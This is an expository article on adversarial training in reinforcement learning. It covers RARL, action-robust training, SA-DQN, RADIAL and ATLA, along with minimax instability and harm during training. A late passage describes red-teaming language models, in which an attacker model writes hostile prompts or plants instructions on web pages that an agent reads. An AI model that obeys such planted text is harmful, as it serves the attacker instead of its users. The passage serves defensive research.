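# Adversarial interventions in reinforcement learning: their dangers during training and what tests without them show

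## Adversarial interventions, robustness and the difference between training and testing

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and changes its behaviour to collect more of them. Agents often do well in the conditions they trained in and much worse when those conditions shift a little, so some developers deliberately make training harder. They add an adversary, which is a procedure or a second learning program that pushes the agent, falsifies its sensor readings or overrides its actions to lower its reward. Each of these acts is an adversarial intervention, and learning under them is adversarial training. After training, the developer normally removes the adversary and deploys the agent.

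Testing an adversarially trained agent without interventions does not show whether it is safer than an agent that never faced an adversary. A good score on such a test is desirable, but an agent can earn it and still fail the next time it is disturbed, and an agent with no adversarial training may score just as well.

### A walking robot as a decision process

HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged robot and a standard task for training algorithms. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao et al., 2018) uses a version with eight links and six powered joints. At each time step $t$, the robot is in a state $s_t$, roughly the positions and speeds of its parts. Its policy $\pi$, usually a neural network, maps the state to an action $a_t$, which here consists of six forces, one per joint. The simulator then computes the next state $s_{t+1}$ and a reward $r_t$, which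 rises with progress and falls with factors such as electricity use and collisions. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps.

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and a rule for getting from one state to the next. The Markov assumption is that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action. A robot with real sensors sees only part of its state, so *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey of the field by Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), has the policy act on an observation $x_t$ instead of the state $s_t$. One way an adversary can attack is by exploiting the difference between the two.

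The return is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as the same reward now. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return. It uses the expected value because the starting position, the policy and the physics may all involve chance.

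### Where an adversary can act

Observations are among the most studied targets, according to *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), and early results explain why. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) altered the screen images given to fully trained policies for four Atari games. The attack computed whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would weaken the policy's preference for its favourite action, then changed every pixel in that direction by the same small amount $\epsilon$. With pixel values running from 0 to 1 and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the return fell by half or more in many cases. Storing the image in the usual 8-bit format would erase a change that small.

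An adversary can also alter the agent's action. The policy may output one force for the knee while the joint delivers another or, in an example from Schott and colleagues, a driver may steer at one angle while the wheels turn at a slightly different one. The adversary can instead leave the agent's inputs and outputs alone and change the environment, for example by pushing the robot's torso. If the push comes after the policy has chosen its action but before the action takes effect, the robot acts on outdated information. If it comes after the movement, the robot observes its new position and can respond at the next step.

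A false sensor reading does not change the robot's true state, so, as Schott and colleagues point out, it affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the policy's action. A push changes the next state whatever the policy does, and the rest of the episode follows from that altered state.

Other interventions work more slowly, through the settings of the environment. Before an episode begins, the adversary picks the friction of the floor, the density of the torso or the strength of the wind. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than sixty tasks, includes changes to the robot's body, such as a torso that grows from 0.3 to 0.5 units long. According to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), changing a few settings often produces more plausible disturbances than a new push at every step. The adversary can also change the layout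 of a scene. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) restricts the adversary to static changes that could have occurred in the original environment, and notes that the gap between training and production can produce such changes unintentionally.

Finally, the adversary can be another agent. Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent against a victim whose policy stayed fixed (discussed in Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022, *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*). The opponent moved its own body in ways that made the victim play badly, without touching the victim's sensors. In a more direct version by Gu and colleagues, one robot arm gets in the way of another.

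Adversarial interventions differ from ordinary noise because they are chosen to do damage. Gu and colleagues compared the two on Ant, a four-legged simulated robot. They gave a language model the task, the current state and the reward, and had it choose disturbances to the robot's observations within a fixed range. For comparison, they drew uniform random noise from the same range. The chosen disturbances lowered performance more than the noise did, and they did more harm when applied every 100 steps than every 500.

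Every adversary also needs a strength limit, which is hard to set. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* warns that attacks that are too strong make the task unsolvable and leave nothing to learn from, while weak ones produce little robustness. In the extreme case described by Schott and colleagues, a policy that must cope with every conceivable environment ends up choosing its actions uniformly at random.

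### Hardening and sabotage

The same techniques can be used to make an agent more robust or to sabotage it. A developer who uses them for robustness knows about the interventions, sets their strength and can switch them off. An outsider who tampers with training wants the agent to learn badly, or to learn a behavior that appears only when a hidden trigger is present. The term "adversarial training" refers only to the developer's own interventions.

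The literature's labels do little to distinguish the two. Xu and colleagues divide attacks on observations into training-time and testing-time attacks. They classify ATLA, in which the developer trains the agent and its adversary in alternation, as a training-time attack, but they put an attack that poisons a network while it is still learning under testing time. It is safer to ask who chose an experiment's interventions, why, and whether the agent was still learning when they happened.

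### Clean return and worst-case return

Let $\nu$ stand for an adversary, meaning a complete rule for when and how to intervene, and write $J(\pi, \nu)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ while $\nu$ is at work:

$$J(\pi, \nu) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\nu}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Writing 0 for the adversary that does nothing, the clean return is $J(\pi, 0)$. The worst-case return is the lowest value that any adversary in a stated class $\mathcal{N}$ can force on the policy:

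$$J_{\min}(\pi) = \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{N}} J(\pi, \nu)$$

For HalfCheetah, the class $\mathcal{N}$ might contain every way of pushing the torso with a force below some limit. If the class includes doing nothing, the worst-case return cannot exceed the clean return. Enlarging the class can lower the worst-case return but never raise it. The claim that a policy is robust is therefore incomplete unless the class is specified, since a policy that is robust to pushes may still fail under false sensor readings.

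Adversarial training aims for a policy with the highest possible worst-case return, $\max_\pi \min_\nu J(\pi, \nu)$. (Schott and colleagues write the same aim as a min-max because their $J$ at that point is a cost.) Worst-case return and clean return, the return without disturbances, can rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one policy earns 3,000 undisturbed and 500 under the worst disturbance, while another earns 2,500 and 2,000. Tests without disturbances will always favor the first policy, even though the second has the higher worst-case return.

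A tester can't run every adversary in a large class, so the lowest return found in testing is only an upper limit on the worst-case return. An untested adversary might lower it further. The return without an adversary is also an upper limit, usually a loose one. Even so, Gu and colleagues usually score robustness by performance "in the original (deployment) environment", while noting that others use the worst case or the average over shifted environments. Robustness scores from different papers may therefore measure different things.

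### Four ways to combine training and testing

Suppose a developer trains a policy $\pi_0$ without an adversary and a policy $\pi_A$ with one, keeping everything else equal. The developer can test each policy with or without interventions.

| | Test without an adversary | Test with an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| **Training without an adversary** | $J(\pi_0, 0)$: how well does ordinary training do the job? | $J(\pi_0, \nu)$: how easily does an ordinary agent break? |
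| **Training with an adversary** | $J(\pi_A, 0)$: what has the adversary left behind in calm conditions? | $J(\pi_A, \nu)$: how well does the hardened agent hold up? |

A single value of $J$ means little without a comparison. Comparing $J(\pi_A, 0)$ with $J(\pi_0, 0)$ shows how adversarial training changed ordinary performance, and comparing $J(\pi_A, \nu)$ with $J(\pi_0, \nu)$ under the same adversary shows whether it protected the policy. A small drop from $J(\pi_A, 0)$ to $J(\pi_A, \nu)$ does not prove robustness, because a policy that already performs badly, such as one that makes a robot lie flat on the floor, may have little performance to lose.

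Packer and colleagues built a similar but larger grid, varying the physics instead of using an adversary. They trained and tested on three versions of each task: default settings, settings drawn at random from a range around the default, and extreme settings outside that range. For HalfCheetah, the default friction was 0.8, the random range ran from 0.5 to 1.1, and the extreme values lay between 0.2 and 0.5 or between 1.1 and 1.4. Each policy trained for 15,000 episodes and was then tested for 1,000. On Hopper, a related task with a one-legged robot, the standard algorithm PPO succeeded in 85.54% of episodes when both training and testing used the default settings. Its success rate was only 10.36% on a measure that combines three pairings of training and test settings in which the test settings fall outside the training range, a weakness that testing on the default settings alone would not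 have revealed.

Packer and colleagues also found that policies trained on random settings sometimes did better on the default setting than policies trained on the default itself, and they suggest that the variation made learning more stable. This is the closest result in their grid to $J(\pi_A, 0)$, and it is encouraging, but it comes from domain randomisation, which varies the settings at random and doesn't pick those that would hurt the policy most.

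Gu and colleagues focus on two settings, one with disturbances in both training and testing and one with disturbances in testing only. On HalfCheetah, random noise in the observations or actions lowered PPO's performance quickly as the noise grew, and more so when the agent had trained without it. This comparison bears on whether training with noise protects an agent against noise in testing. Neither setting covers an agent that trains with disturbances and then works without them, which is what most developers of hardened agents intend. In another experiment, PCRPO, an algorithm designed for safety, did better with noise than without, and Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that suitable disturbance in training may improve performance. That may be right, but the noise was also present in testing, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of noise in training.

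Researchers were slow to make such distinctions routine. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) stated that the vast majority of existing work did not explicitly separate training from testing. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes the separation in its notation, using a subscript for changes to training and a superscript for changes to testing.

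### Freezing the policy

All four cells assume a frozen policy, one whose parameters no longer change. If the agent keeps learning during the test, its policy changes and the score does not measure any single policy. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes online returns, which an agent collects while it learns, from offline returns, which come from running the current policy as if the developer had stopped training and deployed it. The two curves can look alike on a plot even though they measure different things. Online returns under adversarial training include the effects of the adversary's pushes and the agent's own exploration, so a poor training curve may hide a good policy. They also depend on how the agent learns. An on-policy algorithm, such as the TRPO that Huang and colleagues used, learns the value of the behaviour it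 actually carries out, including exploration. An off-policy algorithm, such as their DQN, can use data from any behaviour to learn the value of a different policy, typically the one that always takes the action with the highest estimated value. When an adversary overrides actions, an on-policy learner therefore includes future overrides in the value of its own behaviour, whereas an off-policy learner can leave them out if the record shows which action was executed. Neither can remove the effect of a physical push, which changes the dynamics both are learning from. Freezing the policy stops the learning but keeps its results, and a policy with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, can still adjust within an episode.

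### What "risk" can mean here

A warning that adversarial training is risky may refer to harm done during training. A robot that learns to walk under attack falls more often, and on real hardware falls break things and can hurt people. In simulation the same falls use up computing time. Xu and colleagues make a similar point about self-driving cars, which need safe exploration to avoid crashes during training and also need safety constraints after deployment. Tests of the finished policy cannot detect this harm because it has already happened, but the training log contains evidence of it.

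It may instead mean that the deployed policy is worse than it would have been without the interventions. The robot might have learned a slow, crouching gait that made sense while something kept pushing it but wastes energy when nothing does. A policy can turn out good or bad however many accidents happened during training. The clean test is the right way to check for this, provided that the tester freezes the policy and has a comparable $\pi_0$ as a baseline.

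The remaining danger is that people misread the results. A developer sees a high clean return, knows that the agent trained under attack, and concludes that it will withstand attack. The policy may be exactly as good as the test showed, but the developer has mistaken the clean return, $J(\pi_A, 0)$, for the worst-case return. The harm comes later, when someone sends the robot out on ice or removes its safety harness because of a result measured on a dry, level floor.

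## How an adversary is built into training

Nobody can compute $\max_\pi \min_\nu J(\pi, \nu)$ exactly for a walking robot, because the inner minimum is itself a full learning problem that would need solving again after every small change to the policy. Practical methods approximate it, and they differ mainly in what the adversary may alter, how the developer limits its strength, and how often each side updates.

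### Pushing the body

Much later work starts from RARL, a method that Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) presented in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. It is based on the idea that errors in a simulator act like missing forces. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the effect is like an extra force at the robot's feet, opposing its motion. A policy that copes with well-chosen forces should therefore also cope with floors and body weights that were absent from training.

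RARL is a two-player zero-sum game. At each step the agent and the adversary both observe the true state $s_t$. The agent chooses its joint forces, the adversary chooses its pushes, and the simulator computes the next state from both. The agent then receives the reward $r_t$ and the adversary receives $-r_t$. Pinto and colleagues had the adversary push on the foot of the one-legged Hopper, both feet of the two-legged Walker2d, and the torso and both feet of HalfCheetah. They point out that an adversary in a simulator can also have powers that the agent lacks, such as suddenly changing the friction.

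Training alternates. Both policies start as randomly initialised neural networks. The algorithm first holds the adversary fixed, runs a batch of episodes and updates the agent, and it may do this several times. It then holds the agent fixed, runs new episodes and updates the adversary. On most tasks Pinto and colleagues ran 500 iterations, with TRPO updating both sides. The adversary has to keep learning because an agent that always faced the same one could learn to counter its particular habits and little else. (Some later variants train against several adversaries for much the same reason.)

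The learned pushes can be subtle. One task is to balance a pole on a moving cart. When the cart is moving fast and the pole is upright, the trained adversary pushes in the direction of travel, so the pole falls unless the cart speeds up even more, which may carry it out of bounds. The more obvious attack, pushing against the motion, would only help the cart slow down and steady the pole.

The strength setting in RARL is the largest force the adversary can apply. At zero, RARL reduces to ordinary training. As the limit rises, the episodes come from further into the tail of bad outcomes, so Pinto and colleagues treat the limit as a choice of how pessimistic training should be. They warn that very large forces heavily bias the sample of episodes and make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the agent from doing the task. Learning stops at that point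 because a policy-gradient algorithm such as TRPO makes an action more likely when it led to a better return than expected. If the adversary can topple the robot within a few steps whatever its joints do, every action leads to about the same poor return, and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. The robot also never reaches the states where it would have to learn to walk.

### Taking over the agent's actions

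Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, let the adversary interfere with the action itself. They define two versions, each with a strength setting $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In the probabilistic version, the agent's action $a$ goes through with probability $1-\alpha$, and the adversary's action $\bar a$ replaces it with probability $\alpha$. In the noisy version, the robot always executes a blend of the two, $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha\bar a$. Tessler and colleagues liken the probabilistic version to a sudden shove and the noisy version to a constant force, such as the extra weight of a robot that is heavier than its simulated model.

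The versions look like close relatives, but they can call for different kinds of policy. An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning that it takes the same action every time it is in the same state. The probabilistic version keeps this property. At any step either the agent acts or the adversary does, never both, so the value of a state under best play splits into two separate terms:

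$$v^*(s) = (1-\alpha)\max_{a}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,v^*(s')\big] + \alpha\min_{\bar a}\big[r(s,\bar a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,v^*(s')\big]$$

The agent's choice appears only in the maximum. The threat of later takeovers influences that choice through $v^*(s')$. For example, a robot that may lose control at any moment should keep away from ledges. But once those future values are fixed, the agent only has to pick the action with the highest bracketed value, and choosing randomly among several actions cannot do better than choosing the best one.

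In the noisy version the executed action depends on both choices at once, and an adversary can exploit a predictable agent. Tessler and colleagues prove this with a problem that has one state, actions between $-1$ and $1$, and a reward equal to the square of the executed action. Take $\alpha = 0.1$. If the agent always plays 1, the adversary answers with $-1$, the executed action is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, and the reward is 0.64. Now let the agent toss a fair coin between 1 and $-1$. The cross term in the square averages to zero, which leaves

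$$\mathbb{E}\big[((1-\alpha)a+\alpha\bar a)^2\big] = (1-\alpha)^2+\alpha^2\bar a^2$$

Any push now raises the agent's expected reward, so the adversary does best by playing 0, and the agent earns 0.81. The gap is wider at $\alpha = 0.5$, where the deterministic agent earns nothing and the one that randomises earns 0.25.

For problems with finitely many states, Tessler and colleagues give an algorithm that provably solves the probabilistic version. In each round, the algorithm computes the agent's best reply to the current adversary, then moves the adversary a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards its best one-step reply. Each round multiplies the distance to the solution by at most $1-\eta+\gamma\eta$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and full steps ($\eta = 1$), the distance is guaranteed to shrink by at least one per cent per round.

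Their robots learn differently, by gradient updates to two deterministic neural networks, with $\alpha = 0.1$ in both versions. The probabilistic version gets ten agent updates for every adversary update and the noisy version gets one for one. Tessler and colleagues chose these settings on Hopper, where the probabilistic version did best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15 and worse on either side, while the noisy version reacted erratically to small changes. The settings mostly carried over to other tasks, but on the pole-balancing task the probabilistic version did worse than ordinary training. One of the explanations they offer is that the adversary was too strong for that task. (They also tried to learn robustness from data gathered without the adversary.)

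With a single number, the developer doesn't have to list the masses and frictions the robot might meet, but the agent trains against a narrower class of disturbances. The adversary chooses from the agent's own actions, so training never includes a sideways blow that no combination of joint forces could imitate.

### Falsifying what the agent sees

An adversary that attacks observations alters only the policy's input, whereas RARL and action-robust training change what happens to the robot. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalised this kind of attack as the state-adversarial Markov decision process. When the true state is $s$, the adversary gives the policy a false state $\nu(s)$ from a permitted set $B(s)$ around $s$, and the policy chooses an action from $\pi(a \mid \nu(s))$. The reward and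 the next state still depend on the true $s$ and the chosen action.

The adversary may usually change each component of an observation by up to $\epsilon$. Zhang and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 1/255 for Atari pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, and to 0.075 for Hopper's normalised readings.

The theory is less favourable for false observations than for takeovers. The same false observation can stand for several true states, so a policy can't choose a different action for each. Zhang and colleagues construct a three-state example in which the best ordinary policy earns nothing, because the adversary disguises the states so that every action is wrong. A policy that acts at random is unaffected and earns something. They also use the example to prove that, among policies that depend only on the current observation, there may be no optimal policy, meaning one at least as good as every other from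 every state, because improving the value of one state can lower the value of another. A developer can still try to maximise the expected return from a given distribution of starting states, which is what $J$ measures.

Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that it works badly to train against such an adversary in the obvious way, which is to falsify observations while the agent gathers experience and then run the usual algorithm. On Hopper, PPO trained with attacks on half its steps scored 42 under the strongest of five attacks, compared with about 733 for PPO trained without an adversary. It had barely learned to hop even when tested without attacks. On the Atari game Pong, where scores run from $-21$ to 21, the standard algorithm DQN lost every point under attack, with or without this kind of training.

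Their alternative is to leave the agent's experience alone and simulate the attack inside the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. The justification is a bound. Let $V_\pi(s)$ be the value of a state without an adversary and $\tilde V_\pi(s)$ its value under the worst one. Then

$$\max_s\big[V_\pi(s)-\tilde V_\pi(s)\big] \le C\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)$$

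where $D_{TV}$, the total variation distance, measures from 0 to 1 how much the policy's action probabilities change when $\hat s$ replaces $s$. If small changes to the observation hardly change the action, an attack can't cost much. As a guarantee the bound is very weak. The constant is $C = 2[1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2]$ times the largest possible reward, which at $\gamma = 0.99$ comes to almost 20,000 times that reward, whereas the two values can never differ by more than 200 times it. The inequality therefore rules nothing out unless the policy's action probabilities move by less than about one per cent. It is better read as a reason to penalise sensitivity.

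For DQN, which estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action and takes the highest, let $a^*$ be the action the network prefers when it sees the truth. When it sees $\hat s$ instead, the lead of the strongest rival action over $a^*$ is

$$g_s(\hat s)=\max_{a\neq a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big]$$

This lead is negative as long as $a^*$ stays on top. The penalty looks for the false observation that makes it largest, and adds up the results over a batch of states:

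$$\sum_s\max\Big(-c,\;\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}g_s(\hat s)\Big)$$

Training lowers the lead until $a^*$ wins by at least the small margin $c$ under every permitted falsification, after which the penalty has no further effect. The resulting algorithm, SA-DQN, scored 21 on Pong under the attack that reduced DQN to $-21$. The corresponding method for PPO, SA-PPO, penalises how far the average action can move.

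Someone still has to find the worst $\hat s$ inside the penalty. One option is to search for it by gradient steps, which may miss it and so underestimate the danger. The other is to compute an upper limit on what any $\hat s$ could do, which may overestimate it. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, build their method, RADIAL, on upper limits of this kind. Its loss mixes the ordinary loss with an adversarial one:

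$$\mathcal{L}=\kappa\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{nom}}+(1-\kappa)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

With $\kappa = 1$ this is ordinary training. To obtain $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$, RADIAL sends a whole range of inputs through the network, everything within $\epsilon$ of the true observation, and computes layer by layer the lowest and highest value each unit could take. The result is an interval $[\underline{Q},\overline{Q}]$ for each action. If the interval of the chosen action $a$ lies wholly above the interval of another action $y$, no permitted attack can make the agent switch to $y$. The loss penalises overlap:

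$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}=\mathbb{E}\sum_y Q_{\text{diff}}(s,y)\cdot\max\big(0,\;\overline{Q}(s,y,\epsilon)-\underline{Q}(s,a,\epsilon)+\tfrac12 Q_{\text{diff}}(s,y)\big)$$

$Q_{\text{diff}}$ is the amount by which $a$ beats $y$ on the true observation (zero if it doesn't). Suppose, with invented numbers, that "up" is worth 10 with an interval from 8.5 to 11, and "down" is worth 6 with an interval from 4 to 7.5. The intervals don't overlap, but RADIAL also requires the gap between them to be at least half the difference in value, here 2, and it is only 1. The shortfall of 1, weighted by the difference of 4, adds 4 to the loss. If "down" were worth 9.8, the weight would be only 0.2, since switching between nearly equally good actions does little harm.

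RADIAL can be too pessimistic, because the highest value of $y$ and the lowest value of $a$ may belong to different false observations that can't occur together. However, Oikarinen and colleagues report that it trains 2 to 10 times more efficiently than the SA methods. They decline to call it a "certified defence", because the training bounds don't guarantee anything about observations the agent has yet to see. The protection covers small changes within $\epsilon$, and *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) reports defects in SA-DQN and RADIAL policies under other kinds of change, such as changes in brightness and rotation.

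### Learning the observation attack

SA-DQN and RADIAL make the network less sensitive to changes in individual observations. But some policies are fragile for reasons unrelated to neural networks. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows this on a small grid, where the agent's best route is stored exactly, without a neural network. An adversary that can shift the agent's apparent position by one square sends it into a trap repeatedly.

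The ATLA method reuses RARL's alternating scheme for falsified observations. While the agent's policy stays fixed, the agent and its environment together form an ordinary Markov decision process for the adversary, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can learn to attack. The adversary's actions are false observations, and its reward is $-r_t$. Its network outputs a change $\Delta$, and the training code clips $s+\Delta$ to keep it inside $B(s)$. Attacks learned this way were stronger than earlier ones. On the four-legged Ant, the best previous attack cut ordinary PPO's return from 5,687 to 268, while the learned attack cut it to $-872$ by making the robot walk backwards.

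The agent's problem is harder in ATLA than in RARL. A RARL agent sees the true state, so against a fixed adversary it too faces an ordinary Markov decision process. An ATLA agent sees only falsified observations, so it needs memory to infer the true state from what it has seen and done so far. On the grid, a controller with eight internal memory states almost cancelled the attack's effect. For robots, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, and updated the agent and the adversary once each per round. They trained 21 agents with each method and reported the one with median robustness. The table gives that agent's average return under the most damaging of six types of attack.

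| Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 636 | 1,086 | −872 | −660 |
| SA-PPO | 1,076 | 2,908 | 2,511 | 3,028 |
| ATLA without memory | 976 | 2,213 | 33 | 2,170 |
| ATLA with LSTM | 1,224 | 3,219 | 716 | 2,485 |
| ATLA with LSTM and SA penalty | 1,772 | 3,239 | 3,765 | 4,806 |

According to the paper's text, ATLA without memory beats SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, but SA-PPO scores higher on both in the paper's own table. Returns in many of these cells also varied by several hundred points or more between episodes, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence that one method is better. The combination in the last row scores highest in every environment, and by a wide margin on Ant and HalfCheetah. That fits the view that a fragile network and a fragile plan are separate problems.

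### The gap between the minimax solution and gradient training

In theory, each policy faces the adversary that is worst for it, but in RARL and ATLA it faces one that has had a few gradient updates against a slightly older policy. The agent's return during training is therefore $J(\pi,\nu_k)$ for the current adversary $\nu_k$, which can be well above $\min_\nu J(\pi,\nu)$. Estimates of this minimum can also be far too high. On Ant, SA-PPO's return was 3,412 under the strongest attack known before ATLA and 2,511 under ATLA's learned attack.

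The updates may also never settle. In a toy game where the agent picks a number $x$, the adversary picks $y$, and the return is $xy$, the minimax solution is $x = y = 0$. If the agent and adversary take turns making gradient steps with step size 0.1, the pair $(x,y)$ circles the solution about once every 63 rounds without converging to it. If both update at the same moment, the pair spirals outwards. A developer who stops training and keeps the latest policy gets whatever point on the circle the updates had reached.

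Tessler and colleagues ran into a version of this gap. In their theory of the probabilistic takeover, it doesn't matter which side computes its full best reply and which moves gradually. But when they reversed the roles in practice and gave the adversary most of the updates, performance fell. They suggest that the agent may have had too few updates, or that a faster adversary drives the pair towards a poor solution. Their noisy version has a further problem because both networks are deterministic, while the best policy may be random, as in the coin-tossing example. They call the gradient method a heuristic, which also describes RARL and ATLA.

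### When alternating updates destabilise the system

*On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2020) gives the clearest analysis of how alternation fails. It studies linear-quadratic systems, a standard model in control theory in which the state changes linearly and the penalty grows with the square of the state and of the effort. Everything, including the gradients, is known exactly, so noise and poor function approximation can't explain the failures.

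Their main example has a single number $x$ as its state. The agent's policy is a number $K$, the adversary's is a number $L$, and together they determine how the state moves:

$$x_{t+1}=(2.7+0.45K+0.15L)\,x_t$$

Left alone, the state nearly triples at each step. The system is stable if the factor in brackets lies between $-1$ and $1$. The cost of a step is $(1+K^2-2.0736L^2)\,x_t^2$, which the agent tries to minimise and the adversary to maximise. The last term penalises the adversary for its effort and replaces a limit on its strength. At the minimax solution, $K$ is about $-5.50$ and $L$ about $0.88$, which gives a factor of 0.36, well within the stable range.

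Suppose training starts at $K=-4.6$ and $L=0$. The factor is 0.63, so the agent stabilises the undisturbed system. As the adversary's updates raise $L$ towards 2.47, the factor approaches 1 and the state decays more slowly. The penalty on the adversary's effort is still too small to deter it at that point, since each step adds about $9.5x_t^2$ to the agent's cost even after the penalty is subtracted. The total cost therefore has no upper limit, so the adversary has no best reply and its gradient leads into instability. Zhang, Hu and Başar found that even a step size of $10^{-10}$ did not prevent this.

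A better starting point is not enough either. At $K=-6.6$ the adversary does have a best reply, $L=-2.56$, and the system stays stable under it. But the algorithm then freezes that adversary and updates the agent. The frozen adversary's effort carries a penalty of about $13.6x_t^2$ per step, which is subtracted from the agent's cost because the game is zero-sum. The agent can therefore lower its cost by letting the state grow. With $K$ between about $-3.55$ and $-2.92$, every step has a negative cost, and the total falls without limit as $K$ nears $-2.92$, where the system stops being stable. The gradient moves $K$ toward that value, so the alternating scheme produces a nearly unstable controller even though both sides follow it exactly.

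Zhang, Hu and Başar's remedy is to start the agent from a robustly stabilising policy, which roughly means that the system stays stable even under the adversary's best reply. The agent then takes one small step at a time, and the adversary computes its full best reply before the agent's next step. They prove that, under these conditions, every intermediate policy remains robustly stabilising and the sequence converges to the minimax solution. In their simulations, alternating single steps also worked well from such a start, although training failed with some intermediate numbers of adversary updates per agent step. They also give a procedure for making a stabilising starting policy robustly stabilising.

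This is the reverse of the ten-to-one ratio in the agent's favour that Tessler and colleagues used. The starting points probably explain much of the difference. A randomly initialised network can't keep a robot upright even without disturbances, so a fully trained adversary would leave it nothing to learn from. The linear-quadratic result doesn't carry over directly, because RARL caps the adversary's forces and ends episodes after a fixed number of steps, so costs can't run to infinity. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (Zhai, Luo and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless describes a similar danger in systems that are hard to stabilise, where a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable policy and can make the policy less robust if it gets too far ahead.

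### Newer adversaries and language models

How strong to make the adversary is still an open problem. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, the 2026 paper that warned of unsolvable tasks, addresses much the same difficulty that Pinto and colleagues noted in 2017. In 2025, Gu and colleagues used a language model to choose disturbances, and it did not need to learn the attack from thousands of episodes. If a model like that were the adversary in training, only the agent would need to be trained, which would remove the risk that the two keep cycling through responses to each other. However, the agent could learn the model's habits, as it can with any fixed adversary.

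Developers can apply the same zero-sum scheme to language models. The adversary is a second language model, or a copy of the first, and its action is a hostile prompt. A judge, often another model, scores the reply. The attacker earns reward when the reply is harmful or breaks an instruction, the defender earns reward when it does neither, and reinforcement learning updates them in turn or together. If the defender is an agent that reads web pages, the attacker may instead write text for a page that the agent will open. This resembles a falsified observation, except that the text really is on the page, so the danger lies in obeying it rather than in misperceiving the surroundings. The attack's strength is harder to limit than it is for a robot, because no natural $\epsilon$ measures the distance between two prompts. A developer can restrict the length of the attack, the number of turns or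 the places where hostile text may appear. The defender also needs ordinary requests in its training, just as RADIAL keeps the ordinary loss in its mixture, because a model that refuses everything would withstand every attack in the game but be useless.

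## Harm that can occur while the interventions are running

An agent that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, and an adversary causes more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a walking robot falls only when pushed from the left while its left foot is in the air, which is a tenth of the time. One push per episode, at a random time and from a random one of four sides, would topple it in 2.5% of episodes, or about 10 in 400. A trained adversary observes the robot's state, so it can wait for the left foot to lift and then push from the left, which may make the robot fall in nearly all 400 episodes.

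Pinto and colleagues liken their RARL adversary to hard-example mining, the practice of training a program mostly on the cases it finds difficult. Let $\rho$ be the policy's expected return under one version of the physics. Their aim is to raise

$$\rho_{RC}=\mathbb{E}\big[\rho \mid \rho\le Q_\alpha(\rho)\big]$$

where $Q_\alpha(\rho)$ is the level that marks off the worst fraction $\alpha$ of versions. With $\alpha = 0.1$, only the worst tenth counts, and the adversary is a cheap way of finding it. On hardware, though, the worst tenth is also where most of the breakages are, so the most useful data cost the most to collect. Accidents may not even become rarer as the robot improves, because the adversary keeps learning too and its reward favours whatever still brings the robot down.

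### Simulation and what it leaves out

A fall that only wastes computing time in a simulator can break a real robot. Comparable failures could black out part of a power grid, or damage machines on a live computer network whose owners never agreed to take part. Pinto and colleagues describe real-world training as too expensive, dangerous and time-consuming. They adopt the standard solution of running the adversary only in simulation.

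A policy trained in simulation can come to depend on some detail that holds only in the simulator and then fail on the real machine, because simulated physics never quite matches real physics. RARL's pushes probably prepare the policy for some of these mismatches, but an adversary can exploit only failures that the simulator can produce. For example, an adversary can't train a robot to avoid overheating its motors if the simulator doesn't model overheating.

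### Adversaries on physical machines

Some researchers have run adversaries on hardware. In *LiRA*, Kobayashi (2024) trained a four-legged robot entirely in the real world and reported that an excessive disturbance during debugging tipped it over and broke part of its frame.

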